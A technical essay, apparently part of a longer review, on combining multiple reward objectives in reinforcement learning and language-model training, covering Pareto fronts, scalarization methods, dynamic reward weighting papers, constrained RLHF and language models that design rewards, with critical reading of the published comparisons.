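Researchers often compare sets of policies by their hypervolume, the area (or volume, with more objectives) of the score combinations that a set dominates, measured from a reference point. From the point (0, 0), A and B cover no area and C covers 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding C therefore raises the hypervolume from 0 to 0.16, even though nobody with linear preferences would choose it. From the point (−1, −1), A and B cover an area of 3, and C still adds 0.16. Depending on the arbitrary choice of reference point, C accounts for all of the hypervolume or about 5% of it. Hayes and colleagues recommend other measures, partly because a gain in hypervolume doesn't correspond to any particular gain for a user.

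### Filling the dent with a coin flip

Linear weights miss the dents in a Pareto front, but *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) shows that this matters less often than two later papers suggest. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), on editing trained networks to meet requirements such as fairness, calls the missed dents a "fundamental limitation" of linear weights. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the limitation as central and well established.

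If the service flips a coin for each request and sends it to A or B, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5). That beats C on both objectives, so C is no longer on the front. For any dent in the front, mixing the policies on either side achieves every point on the straight line between them. Any policy above that line would be the best for some weights, so the convex coverage set would already include it or an equally good one. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a convex coverage set is enough if people's preferences are linear or random policies are acceptable. People who want a range of policies therefore need the full Pareto front only when their preferences may be nonlinear and the policies must be deterministic.

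Even a deterministic policy can sometimes fill the dent. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the discount factor is above 0.5, alternating between the first two actions beats always taking the third on both objectives.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a general version for problems with finitely many states and actions. If the objectives differ only in their rewards, and not in how the environment responds, the average scores of all possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, finitely many corners and no dents. Every policy on its Pareto front is optimal for some set of positive weights. Reward components in language-model training meet the condition because they all score the same responses, and language models already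 choose their words at random. But the theorem describes ideal policies, and a real network can't represent all of them or reliably find the best. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* reports only one comparison, in which a method designed to reach dents produced a front much like the one from linear weights but needed fewer weight settings to cover it.

A more practical weakness of linear weights is that they give poor control over the resulting policy. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2) on two objectives. With equal weights, every random mix of the two has the same total, so training could end at any of them. With a weight of 0.51 on the first objective, always taking the second action is best, and with 0.49, always taking the first is best. No choice of weights makes an even mix the only best policy.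 On a Pareto front made of corners and flat sides, a team can change a weight over a wide range without any effect and then find that the policy changes abruptly. The length weight in Liu and colleagues' sweep behaved a little like this, with almost no effect between 1.0 and 0.5.

### When the average is the wrong standard

The coin flip gives half the users a thorough answer they can't read and the other half a readable answer with no substance. If each user values an answer by the lower of its two scores, nobody gets anything useful, even though the average scores look balanced.

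Hayes and colleagues separate two standards that a weighted sum can't tell apart. Let $r$ be the pair of scores for one answer, and let the utility $u(r)$ be the lower of the two. The utility of expected returns averages the scores first:

$$u(E[r]) = \min(0.5,\ 0.5) = 0.5$$

The expected utility of returns values each answer first and then averages:

$$E[u(r)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min(0, 1) = 0$$

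C gets 0.4 by either standard, so the coin flip beats C on the first standard and loses to C on the second. The two standards always agree when the utility is linear.

Whether to judge a policy by its average outcome or by each single outcome depends on how people use it. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. A patient choosing a treatment may get only one attempt. Randomness can also be unacceptable whatever the average, for example when a policy for operating a dam has some chance of flooding the town below.

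Someone who asks an assistant a question is usually more like the patient than the flexible commuter. Language models allow a simple remedy that needs no Pareto method. The model normally gets one reward for a finished response, so the team can apply the utility to each response before averaging, for example by using the lower of the two scores as the reward. A and B then earn 0 and C earns 0.4. The gates on brevity and format rewards work on the same principle. This is harder in tasks with rewards at many steps, because most algorithms rely on splitting the total into reward received now and reward still to come, and a nonlinear utility doesn't split that way. Hayes and colleagues note that the agent may then have to track the reward it has already collected.

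### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization replaces the weighted sum with a rule about the worst shortfall. Let $V_i$ be a policy's average score on objective $i$, $V_i^*$ the best score that any policy achieves on it, and $\lambda_i$ a positive weight. The best policy is the one that minimizes

$$\max_i\ \lambda_i\,(V_i^* - V_i)$$

(Some versions add a small constant to each $V_i^*$.) With weights of 0.5, A and B each miss the best score by 1 on one objective, which gives 0.5. C misses by 0.6 on both, which gives 0.3, so C wins. It also wins whenever the weight on thoroughness is between 0.375 and 0.625. But if the coin flip is allowed, its average shortfall of 0.5 on each objective gives 0.25, so the coin flip beats C again. Chebyshev scalarization can select an option in a dent, but when applied to average scores it still ignores how individual users fare.

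Qiu and colleagues prove that varying the weights in this rule reaches every Pareto-optimal policy, even among deterministic policies. The rule also gives finer control than linear weighting. In their example with two actions, a weight of $\lambda$ on the first objective gives a policy that takes the second action with probability $\lambda$, apart from the effect of the small constant. Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 changes that probability by two percentage points, whereas the same change in a linear weight would reverse the policy completely.

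This rule has drawbacks too. Two policies with the same worst shortfall tie, even if one dominates the other, so the version in Roijers and colleagues' survey adds a small share of the total shortfall to break the tie. The maximum is also awkward to optimize, because it changes abruptly when a different objective becomes the worst. Qiu and colleagues' algorithms work only for random policies, leaving the deterministic case open. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective methods, finds that a smoothed version handles dents in the front better than weighted sums do but still has trouble when the front is also broken into separate pieces. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* tried nonlinear rules with the PPO algorithm, and one variant made the training signal too noisy for PPO's limit on the size of each update to control.

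The formula still contains weights. Maximizing the lowest score instead also involves a choice of weights, one that nobody has examined, because it treats a tenth of a point on one scale as equal to a tenth on another. Grand-Clément shows that this rule can also miss Pareto-optimal policies. In his example, it ranks a policy worth (1, 1) equally with one worth (1, 2), and it never selects one worth (0.5, 4).

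### Producing a range of policies

The most direct way to offer several trade-offs is to train one policy for each set of weights. A plain grid of weights wastes runs, because many settings lead to the same policy. Optimistic Linear Support, which *SURF* (2026) calls a standard baseline, uses the results so far to choose which weights to try next. In the example, runs with all the weight on one objective produce A and B. Their totals, $w$ and $1-w$, are equal at $w = 0.5$, so the method trains there next. If it finds no total above 0.5, it can stop, because the three runs have established the whole convex coverage set. The best achievable total is a convex function of $w$, so it can't rise above the straight lines between the three known points, and A and B already reach those lines. This assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weights, which a team can't be sure of when results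 vary by seed.

Some methods train without weights by combining the gradients of the objectives directly. According to *SURF*, these methods typically return one solution per run and don't let the user specify the trade-off.

Another approach is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. It is trained on many different weights, so a user can change them afterwards. Hayes and colleagues describe a comparison in which one such network worked better than a collection of separate ones when preferences changed in real time. But changing the input doesn't always change the behaviour as intended. *GraphAllocBench* reports policies that collapsed to a few local solutions and missed parts of the Pareto front. When one objective rarely gave rewards, the policy failed to reach that objective's extreme values even when the user asked for them.

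Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, average the parameters of separately trained models. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-7B to summarize news, once with a reward for completeness and once with a reward for factual accuracy. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of the two resulting models, the merged model has the parameters

$$\theta = (1-c)\,\theta_1 + c\,\theta_2$$

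Varying $c$ from 0 to 1 gives a continuous range of models from only two training runs. Their front had much the same shape as the front from many runs with different reward weights. The researchers measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate runs. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for separate runs.

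They also tried it on a penalty that people usually tune by hand. A simulated humanoid earned a reward for speed minus $\alpha$ times its effort, and they trained one policy with $\alpha = 0$ and another with $\alpha = 1$. Merging the two policies gave useful compromises, although a policy trained directly with $\alpha = 0.5$ was slightly better.

It is surprising that averaging parameters works at all, since a network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the working hypothesis that the merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the same weighted average of the two models' scores. For A and B with $c = 0.5$, that would mean at least 0.5 on both qualities. The hypothesis held in their experiments, where both models started from the same pretrained network and stayed close to it. It fails for networks trained from scratch, and no full theoretical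 guarantee exists. A merged model might write balanced answers or alternate between the two styles, and we couldn't tell which from average scores alone.

### Picking a point

All these methods produce a list of policies from which someone still has to choose. Rame and colleagues suggest trying several values of $c$ and keeping the one that scores highest on validation samples. This inflates the winner's score in the same way as choosing among $m$ training runs. Trying a new value of $c$ requires only an evaluation, so a team can easily try a hundred, but neighbouring merged models are similar, which should limit the inflation.

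Noise also distorts the Pareto front. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that models on the front of the validation data may not be on the front of the test data. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) proves that, with a large enough sample, the solutions that look Pareto-optimal on it include approximations of all the truly optimal ones, but some of the others may be close to a truly optimal solution on only some of the objectives.

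A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 20 models are equally good on two objectives, and their measured scores differ only through independent errors. Rank the models by their first score. The model in place $k$ is on the front only if it has the highest second score of the top $k$, which has a probability of $1/k$. The expected number of models on the front is therefore

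$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{20} \approx 3.6$$

With three objectives it is about 7.3. A chart of the results would appear to show several distinct trade-offs where there are none, and adding objectives would increase the number of these apparent trade-offs.

Still, choosing from a front has advantages over setting weights in advance. Roijers and colleagues argue that setting weights means judging hypothetical trade-offs, which people find much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues add that an engineer who sets the weights is guessing at the preferences of the people who should be making the decision. They cite research on controlling a clutch that should engage quickly and smoothly. A first study used a single reward and got acceptable results. A later one examined the policies produced by several utility functions, and some were better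 than those in the first study. Having a set of policies also lets the user switch to another one without retraining if their preferences change.

Looking at the alternatives can also restart the tuning. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a city notices that its candidate policies for controlling traffic leave high pollution around a school, so it splits pollution into two objectives and trains again. The correction is legitimate, but the new objective came from inspecting results, just as a new reward component does in hand tuning.

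The invented mathematics team could have applied the idea to its four models. Round 3 was more accurate than round 2 (69% against 66%) and used fewer tokens (2,500 against 2,600), so it dominated round 2. That leaves rounds 1, 3 and 4 to choose from. Moving from round 3 to round 4 gains 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, if the gain is real, and makes responses 24% longer. The team didn't weigh the added length because it was looking only at the score. If it had agreed beforehand that every 100 extra tokens must add at least half a point of accuracy, it would have stayed with round 3, since round 4 adds only a quarter of a point per 100 tokens. That rule is also a scalarization weight, but it is in units that users can understand and argue about, and it applies to measured results instead of the training reward.

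## Do other methods beat fixed weights in experiments?

Papers that propose new methods for combining rewards usually report that they beat fixed weights. This is weaker evidence if the researchers didn't tune the fixed weights well. A new method with tuned settings may beat two or three weightings picked in advance but still lose to a tuned weighting. The evidence is also weaker if the researchers used the reported scores to choose the settings. Each of the recent comparisons on language models has at least one of these weaknesses.

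### A multiplier driven by validation scores

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, proposed two ways of adjusting rewards during training. They tested both mainly on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Each answer scored 0 or 1 on each of accuracy, conciseness (being shorter than the recent average) and clarity. The clarity check looked for explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second", so a high clarity score mostly means that the model uses such words.

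The hypervolume method starts from weights that a person has set. Before training, it scores the model on a validation set and stores the scores in an archive. At each step, the model answers a batch of questions and the algorithm adds up the weighted rewards as usual. It then multiplies every total by the same factor $m$, updates the model and scores it on the validation set again. If the new scores add hypervolume to the archive, they join it. The factor for the next step is

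$$m = 0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta HV)$$

where $\Delta HV$ is the added hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 after a step without progress and approaches 2 after a large advance.

Multiplying the whole sum by $m$ leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, even though Lu and colleagues call this dynamic reward weighting. With GRPO, $m$ should have almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor that all the totals share. In algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation, $m$ works like a learning rate that rises after progress on the validation set.

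Lu and colleagues compared the hypervolume method with three fixed weightings under GRPO and two simpler relatives, REINFORCE and RLOO. The weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 in the first weighting, equal in the second, and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 in the third. The hypervolume method did better on all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons and had mixed results in the other five. For example, compared with the accuracy-focused weights under RLOO, it raised accuracy from 82.7% to 82.9%, but it also lengthened answers from 677 to 813 tokens and lowered clarity from 0.965 to 0.940.

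The GRPO rows give a rough measure of the noise in these results. If the researchers used the standard GRPO formula, the runs with and without the multiplier were nearly repeats of each other. They still differed by up to 1.8 points in accuracy and about 80 tokens in length, which is as large as most of the gains in the table. The REINFORCE results include two of the four clear wins, but each entry is the fastest-converging of three runs. With equal weights, REINFORCE had the largest multipliers and did worse than the fixed weighting on accuracy and clarity. Lu and colleagues attribute this to overly aggressive updates, as one would expect from too high a learning rate.

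This method moves part of the tuning loop inside training by using validation scores after every update, whereas someone tuning by hand reads them after each run. A single factor per step can only speed training up or slow it down, so the model probably has little chance to fit the quirks of the validation problems. But the team can no longer use those problems as a held-out evaluation. Lu and colleagues reported their results on a separate test set.

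### Weights computed from gradients

The second method does change the ratios, and it doesn't need validation scores. At each step, it computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each objective, which is the change to the model's parameters that would raise that objective fastest. It then measures how well each gradient agrees with the sum of all of them:

$$I_i = g_i \cdot \sum_k g_k = \lVert g_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq i} g_i\cdot g_k$$

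The first term is large when the objective can still improve quickly, and the second is large when improving it also helps the others. The method multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If three equal weights have exponents of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, they become 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. The model then trains on the reweighted sum. In the mathematics experiment, the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight shifted to accuracy.

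The method has a built-in preference, even though nobody has to state one. Lu and colleagues derived the rule by finding the weights that would most improve the plain sum of the objectives at the next step, so the goal is still a fixed weighting of 1:1:1. The method also depends on the units of each score. If clarity were scored from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its gradient would be ten times as long and the first term of $I_i$ a hundred times as large.

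In the paper's own comparison, the gradient method beat all three fixed weightings on every objective with REINFORCE. With GRPO, it matched the best of them on accuracy, and its answers were at least 22% shorter. With RLOO, it gave the shortest and clearest answers but was a point less accurate than the efficiency-focused weighting. But those fixed-weight runs appear to have used training settings chosen for the gradient method, including a learning rate that shrinks over time. The hypervolume experiments used the same three weightings with a constant learning rate. The table shows accuracy, average length in tokens and clarity, and both of its fixed-weight columns use the efficiency-focused weights.

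| Algorithm | Gradient method | Fixed weights, shrinking rate | Fixed weights, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.7%, 650, 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 | 75.5%, 1,361, 0.825 | 77.8%, 676, 0.985 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 | 83.0%, 565, 0.967 |

With GRPO, fixed weights and a constant learning rate did about as well as the gradient method. With RLOO, they gave shorter and more accurate answers. The gradient method had a clear lead in accuracy only with REINFORCE, and its answers there were almost twice as long. The two sets of runs may differ in more than the learning rate, but changing the settings evidently improved the fixed-weight results about as much as changing the weighting method did.

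The three fixed weightings also cover a narrow range. The weight on accuracy ranged from two thirds of the weight on conciseness to twice that weight. In Liu and colleagues' sweep, lowering the length weight made a clear difference only once it reached a quarter of the weight on correctness, so a team tuning by hand would have tried a wider range. Lu and colleagues report searching several learning rates, schedules and values of $\mu$ for their own method.

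The methods helped least where the goals conflicted. On two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy, and Lu and colleagues report only limited gains. Qwen3-8B could apparently give shorter answers without losing accuracy, so the choice of weights mattered less.

### Giving more weight to what varies

Computing a gradient for each objective is slow. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, propose a cheaper rule based on the observation that models learn some rewards sooner than others. Once nearly every response earns a reward, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Their method, stage-aware weighting, calculates each component's coefficient of variation in the current batch, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. A component's weight is its share of the total:

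$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

For a reward of 0 or 1 with pass rate $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. If 60% of responses are correct and 95% are correctly formatted, the coefficients are 0.82 and 0.23, so correctness gets a weight of 0.78 and format 0.22. Under GRPO, a component's influence is its weight times its spread. If all prompts are equally hard, this product is proportional to $1-p$, the rate at which the model fails on that component. In this example, correctness has 8 times as much influence as format, compared with about 2 times under equal weights.

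This rule also depends on an implicit choice of where zero falls on each reward's scale. Adding a constant to a reward doesn't affect GRPO's advantages, but it does change the coefficient of variation. A reward with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has a coefficient of 0.4. Adding 1 to every score lowers the coefficient to 0.13, and the reward loses about two thirds of its weight relative to the others. He and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their tool-calling task, where correctness ran from −3 to 3, they had to shift the scores before applying the rule.

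They trained models to call software functions and tested them on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public benchmark:

| Model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient method | Stage-aware weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
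| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |

Stage-aware weighting came first in all four rows, but its lead over equal weights ranged from 0.08 to 1.04 points. The benchmark has 3,331 cases, so a single score near 35% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points. He et al. averaged four evaluations of each model, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from training with a different seed. Lu et al.'s gradient method did worse than equal weights in one row.

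The only fixed weights in this comparison were equal, so it doesn't show whether unequal weights, such as 2 to 1, would have done even better. In a second task, summarizing Reddit posts, stage-aware weighting raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same Gemini model, using the same rubric, provided both the training reward and the final scores, so a style of summary that exploited the judge in training would also have scored well in the test, even though the posts were new.

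The methods differ most clearly in how much they slow training. Stage-aware weighting made each training step less than 3% slower, while the gradient method made it 159% to 189% slower with only two rewards. Lu and colleagues found that their gradient method reached its best trade-offs in 12% fewer steps with GRPO, but at these speeds it would take more than twice as long.

### Ranking responses by dominance

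Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) apply Pareto dominance to single responses in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*. Their agents solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter or answer questions with a search engine. They receive one reward for a right answer and another for using few tool calls. The second reward roughly halves with each call beyond the fewest that any successful attempt has needed.

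Training has two stages. The first multiplies the weighted reward by a smoothed version of Lu and colleagues' hypervolume factor and applies GRPO, so the factor should cancel here too. The second sorts each group of attempts into ranks. Attempts that no other attempt dominates get rank 1, those that only rank-1 attempts dominate get rank 2, and so on. An attempt's advantage depends mainly on its rank, and the weighted reward only adjusts the order within a rank.

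Take four attempts at a problem that can be solved with one call, and weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.4 for efficiency:

| Attempt | Accuracy reward | Efficiency reward | Rank | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, one call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right, three calls | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Wrong, one call | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Wrong, three calls | 0 | 0.25 | 3 | 1 |

The second and third attempts share a rank because each is better than the other on one objective. A person might consider a wrong answer that used few resources far worse than a right one that used many, but no choice of weights can put the two more than half a point apart. In that sense, ranking by dominance gives people less control over the trade-off than a weighted sum does.

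With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method solved 80.0% of the MATH500 problems using 0.9 calls on average. An agent trained only for accuracy solved 77.8% with 2.1 calls, and MO-GRPO solved 71.2% with 2.0. On Natural Questions, a set of 7,830 factual questions, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 48.0% correctly with 0.9 searches, while the best rival answered 44.4% with 1.0 searches.

An ablation suggests that ranking explains only part of this lead. When Li and colleagues replaced ranking with ordinary GRPO advantages, the model scored 77.0% on MATH500 and 46.9% on Natural Questions, with 1.0 tool calls on both. That version is in effect a fixed weighted sum, since the hypervolume factor cancels. It still beat MO-GRPO by almost six points on both benchmarks, so much of the gain must come from the reward or other parts of the training. Ranking added another 3.0 points on MATH500 and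 1.1 on Natural Questions. Counting only test noise, these gains are about 1.7 and 2 standard errors, so ranking may well help a little.

Removing the hypervolume factor lowered scores by 0.9 points on MATH500 and 0.7 on Natural Questions. Li and colleagues interpret this as evidence against static weights. But the factor should have no effect under standard GRPO, so the difference may be seed noise. If it is, the gain from ranking is also less certain.

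The method still needs weights, and they can matter more than the ranking. Changing them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.2 and 0.8 lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on MATH500 and 6.7 on Natural Questions. The main results include scores on these two benchmarks and use the pair of weights that did best on both, out of five tested. If the pair was chosen because of those tests, the published scores are slightly inflated. The four less extreme pairs scored between 78.2% and 80.0% on MATH500, about the spread that chance would produce among equally good settings.

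### The same dispute in multi-task learning

Researchers had a similar argument in 2022 about multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and someone has to weight their losses (the errors that training tries to reduce). Several groups had published optimizers that adjust the balance automatically. PCGrad removes the part of each task's gradient that points against another task's, and MGDA looks for a change that improves every task at once. The papers that introduced these optimizers typically reported that they beat a weighted sum of the losses.

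Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022) tested the special optimizers against the simplest alternative, which adds up the losses with every weight equal to 1. They gave the plain sum the usual single-task safeguards against overfitting, and none of the special optimizers consistently beat it. In the image experiments, they chose models on validation data and reported scores on separate test data. They note that several earlier papers had reported validation results, which makes overfitting easier.

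Kurin and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on Meta-World, the simulated robot arm, with sets of 10 and 50 tasks. Earlier papers had found that PCGrad beat the plain sum on it. After Kurin and colleagues enlarged the store of past experience, penalized large policy parameters and changed how they normalized rewards, no optimizer was significantly better than the plain sum. With 50 tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours to train, while PCGrad and MGDA each took more than a week. These scores are less reliable than the image results because each is a run's best average success rate at any point in training. Meta-World's tasks are also separate jobs, whereas a language model's reward components all apply to the same response and can conflict more directly.

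In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the fixed weights thoroughly, which the language-model comparisons did not do. They trained networks to translate English into two languages, using nine weightings and six learning rates, or 54 models for each pair of languages. For French and Chinese, every multi-task optimizer fell on the same trade-off curve as the fixed weights. In most runs, the weights the optimizers computed hardly changed. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had far less data, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 beat all the optimizers on both languages.

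They also found a reason earlier papers had disagreed. When they simulated researchers who try only three widely spaced learning rates, the best score varied six to seven times as much as between random seeds. A new method can therefore seem better because its developers happened to try a good learning rate for it, and repeating the runs with new seeds wouldn't reveal the mistake. The same problem could affect Lu and colleagues' comparison. Xin and colleagues studied only supervised learning, where a model learns from correct answers, and left reinforcement learning as an open question.

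The number of combinations to test rises quickly with the number of fixed weights. A grid with nine levels per weight has 81 combinations for two free weights and 6,561 for four. Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, propose population-based training as a shortcut. It trains several models at once with different weights. At intervals, it replaces the models that have the worst validation scores with copies of the best and slightly varies the copies' weights. In their experiments on images, equal weights were rarely the best, even when the final measure was a plain average over tasks. Weightings often ranked similarly for small and large models of one family, so a team could search on a small model first. This may not hold as well for reward weights, since the best weight in *OASES* differed between models of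 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### Limits instead of weights

Constrained training replaces some of the weights with limits. Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots, maximizes a helpfulness reward $r$ while keeping the average of a harm score $c$ at or below a threshold $d$. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, describe how it combines the two in an expression called a Lagrangian:

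$$L = E[r] - \lambda\,(E[c] - d)$$

Training raises $L$ by changing the model and also adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$. In the standard update with step size $\eta$,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(E[c] - d)\bigr)$$

so the multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. Suppose the invented mathematics team limits average length to 2,500 tokens, measures length in thousands and sets $\eta$ to 0.1. A model that averages 3,100 tokens is 0.6 over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.06 at the next update, and length becomes more costly until the answers are short enough.

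At any moment, this is still a weighted sum. $\lambda d$ doesn't depend on the model, so $L$ ranks policies exactly as $r - \lambda c$ would. The algorithm searches for the weight that satisfies the limit, which a person would otherwise do over several training runs. The multiplier can adjust if the learning rate or the algorithm changes, so a limit should transfer to a new setup better than a fixed weight does. None of the experiments here tests this.

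The search for $\lambda$ doesn't always settle. Suppose the assistant has two policies, one that scores 1 for thoroughness and 0 for readability, and another that scores the reverse. The team maximizes thoroughness and requires an average readability of at least 0.5. An even mix of the two policies would meet the limit, but no $\lambda$ singles it out, nor would any other linear weights. The thorough policy has the higher total when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the readable one does when it is above 1. Training may therefore swing between the two, so that readability meets the limit on average over time but the model at any given step falls short of it or overshoots it. Pandit and colleagues make a related criticism of Safe RLHF, whose guarantees hold only on average over training.

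They replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

$$E[r] - \lambda\,\max(0,\ E[c] - d)$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, exceeding the limit can gain at most $R_{\max}$, so the best policy exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon$ when $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. With a maximum reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, $\lambda$ must be at least 100. Pandit and colleagues state the theorem for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, where $\lambda$ must be twice as large for this argument to hold. In practice they use a moderate value and test several, so a person is again choosing the number. The guarantee also covers only the best policy and its average harm score, so individual responses can still exceed the limit.

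Human evaluators preferred the new method's responses in about 60% of comparisons. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the model that scores harm, so this result doesn't show that a fixed penalty beats an adaptive multiplier. The old scorer compared responses with one another and tended to react to keywords. It gave 0.80, which counts as unsafe, to a response telling a novelist to call a locksmith, while the new one gave 0.05. The same threshold can therefore allow very different responses depending on the scorer.

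A team still has to choose the threshold, and can tune it against an evaluation just as it would tune a weight. The mathematics team would be doing this if it raised its limit from 2,500 to 3,000 tokens because the test score went up. The advantage of a limit is that people can sometimes set it for reasons unrelated to the score. A product team may know how long users will wait for an answer, but nobody knows in advance that brevity is worth 0.05 of a right answer.

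### Performance and overfitting

The evidence doesn't show that any of these methods performs better than well-tuned fixed weights on language models. Stage-aware weighting takes little extra compute and may improve slightly on equal weights, and ranking by dominance may add a point or two. The gradient method is harder to justify because one run takes more than twice the compute of a run with fixed weights. Automatic search for fixed weights has better support, at least in simulated robotics, where Dierkes and colleagues' tuned weights beat the default ones after retraining with new seeds.

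None of these comparisons tests whether the alternatives overfit less. To test that, researchers would have to tune both the fixed weights and the new method against one evaluation, with the same number of runs, and then compare how much each loses on fresh data. The closest figures come from Xin and colleagues' work on CelebA, a set of labelled photographs of faces. A weighted sum had an average error of 8.73% on validation data and 9.23% on test data, a gap of 0.50 points. The gap was 0.46 points for PCGrad and 0.29 for MGDA. But the validation and test photographs may differ in difficulty, and the researchers searched over learning rates and other training settings, not task weights. Many of the CelebA error rates in other papers were close to the validation figures, which suggests that some of the reported progress came from using noisy data to choose the best moment to stop training.

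In principle, computing weights from training data should reduce overfitting to the watched evaluation. Stage-aware weighting and the gradient method don't use validation scores, so the evaluation would not influence the weights if a team used either method with its published settings. It would influence them again if the team adjusted those settings in response to evaluation scores. Lu and colleagues' search list for the gradient method has three learning rates, four schedules, three values of $\mu$ and two clipping ranges, which makes 72 combinations. With the hypervolume method or population-based training, validation scores also affect the model during each run, so the number of runs a team reports understates how often it used the evaluation.

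## What changes when a language model does the tuning?

A language model can replace the team in the tuning loop. It reads a description of the task and the metrics from earlier training runs, then proposes new weights or writes new reward code. After a training run with these changes, it uses the results to make its next proposal. Unlike the formulas that adjust weights during training, a language model can also add reward components that nobody listed in advance.

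### Eureka and its successors

The loop goes back to *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave GPT-4 a simulated robot's environment code and a task description, and GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a policy with each one and scored the policy by the task's own metric, such as the success rate. It then added the best reward function to the prompt, with a summary of how the metric and each reward component had changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Each search had five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, which produced 400 reward functions for each task.

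The summary helps because a single score doesn't show why a reward failed. For example, a component that never changes during training may need a different scale.

The resulting rewards beat those written by the benchmarks' experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Ma, Liang and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, so a single lucky seed can't explain the result, and they used algorithm settings that suited the human rewards. But GPT-4 had hundreds of attempts to score well on the metric used in the comparison, while the experts had written their rewards before the comparison was set up.

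Later systems changed what the model searches over. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (2024) and its short version, *ERFSL* (2026), separate writing the reward components from searching for their weights. The model first estimates the size of each component and chooses weights that put them all on the same scale, which might have prevented the failure of the translation model that stopped writing Japanese. The language model then proposes five groups of weights per round, based on summaries of the training logs. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the model also writes the metric used to judge its rewards, so no person has to define success in numbers. *R^2E* (2026) gives the model separate roles for exploration and cautious refinement, but leaves open how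 to decide when to stop searching.

### A language model and an expert with the same information

*Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* (Afonso, Leite and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's o3 model with a human expert at tuning the reward weights for a simulated racing car. The car was rewarded for speed and for following a set path, and penalized for leaving the road. Both tuners saw only text describing the goal, the weights tried so far and statistics such as the success rate and average speed, and could not watch the car drive. After an initial guess, each had five rounds of feedback. The table shows how often the car completed a lap.

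| Round | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Initial guess | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
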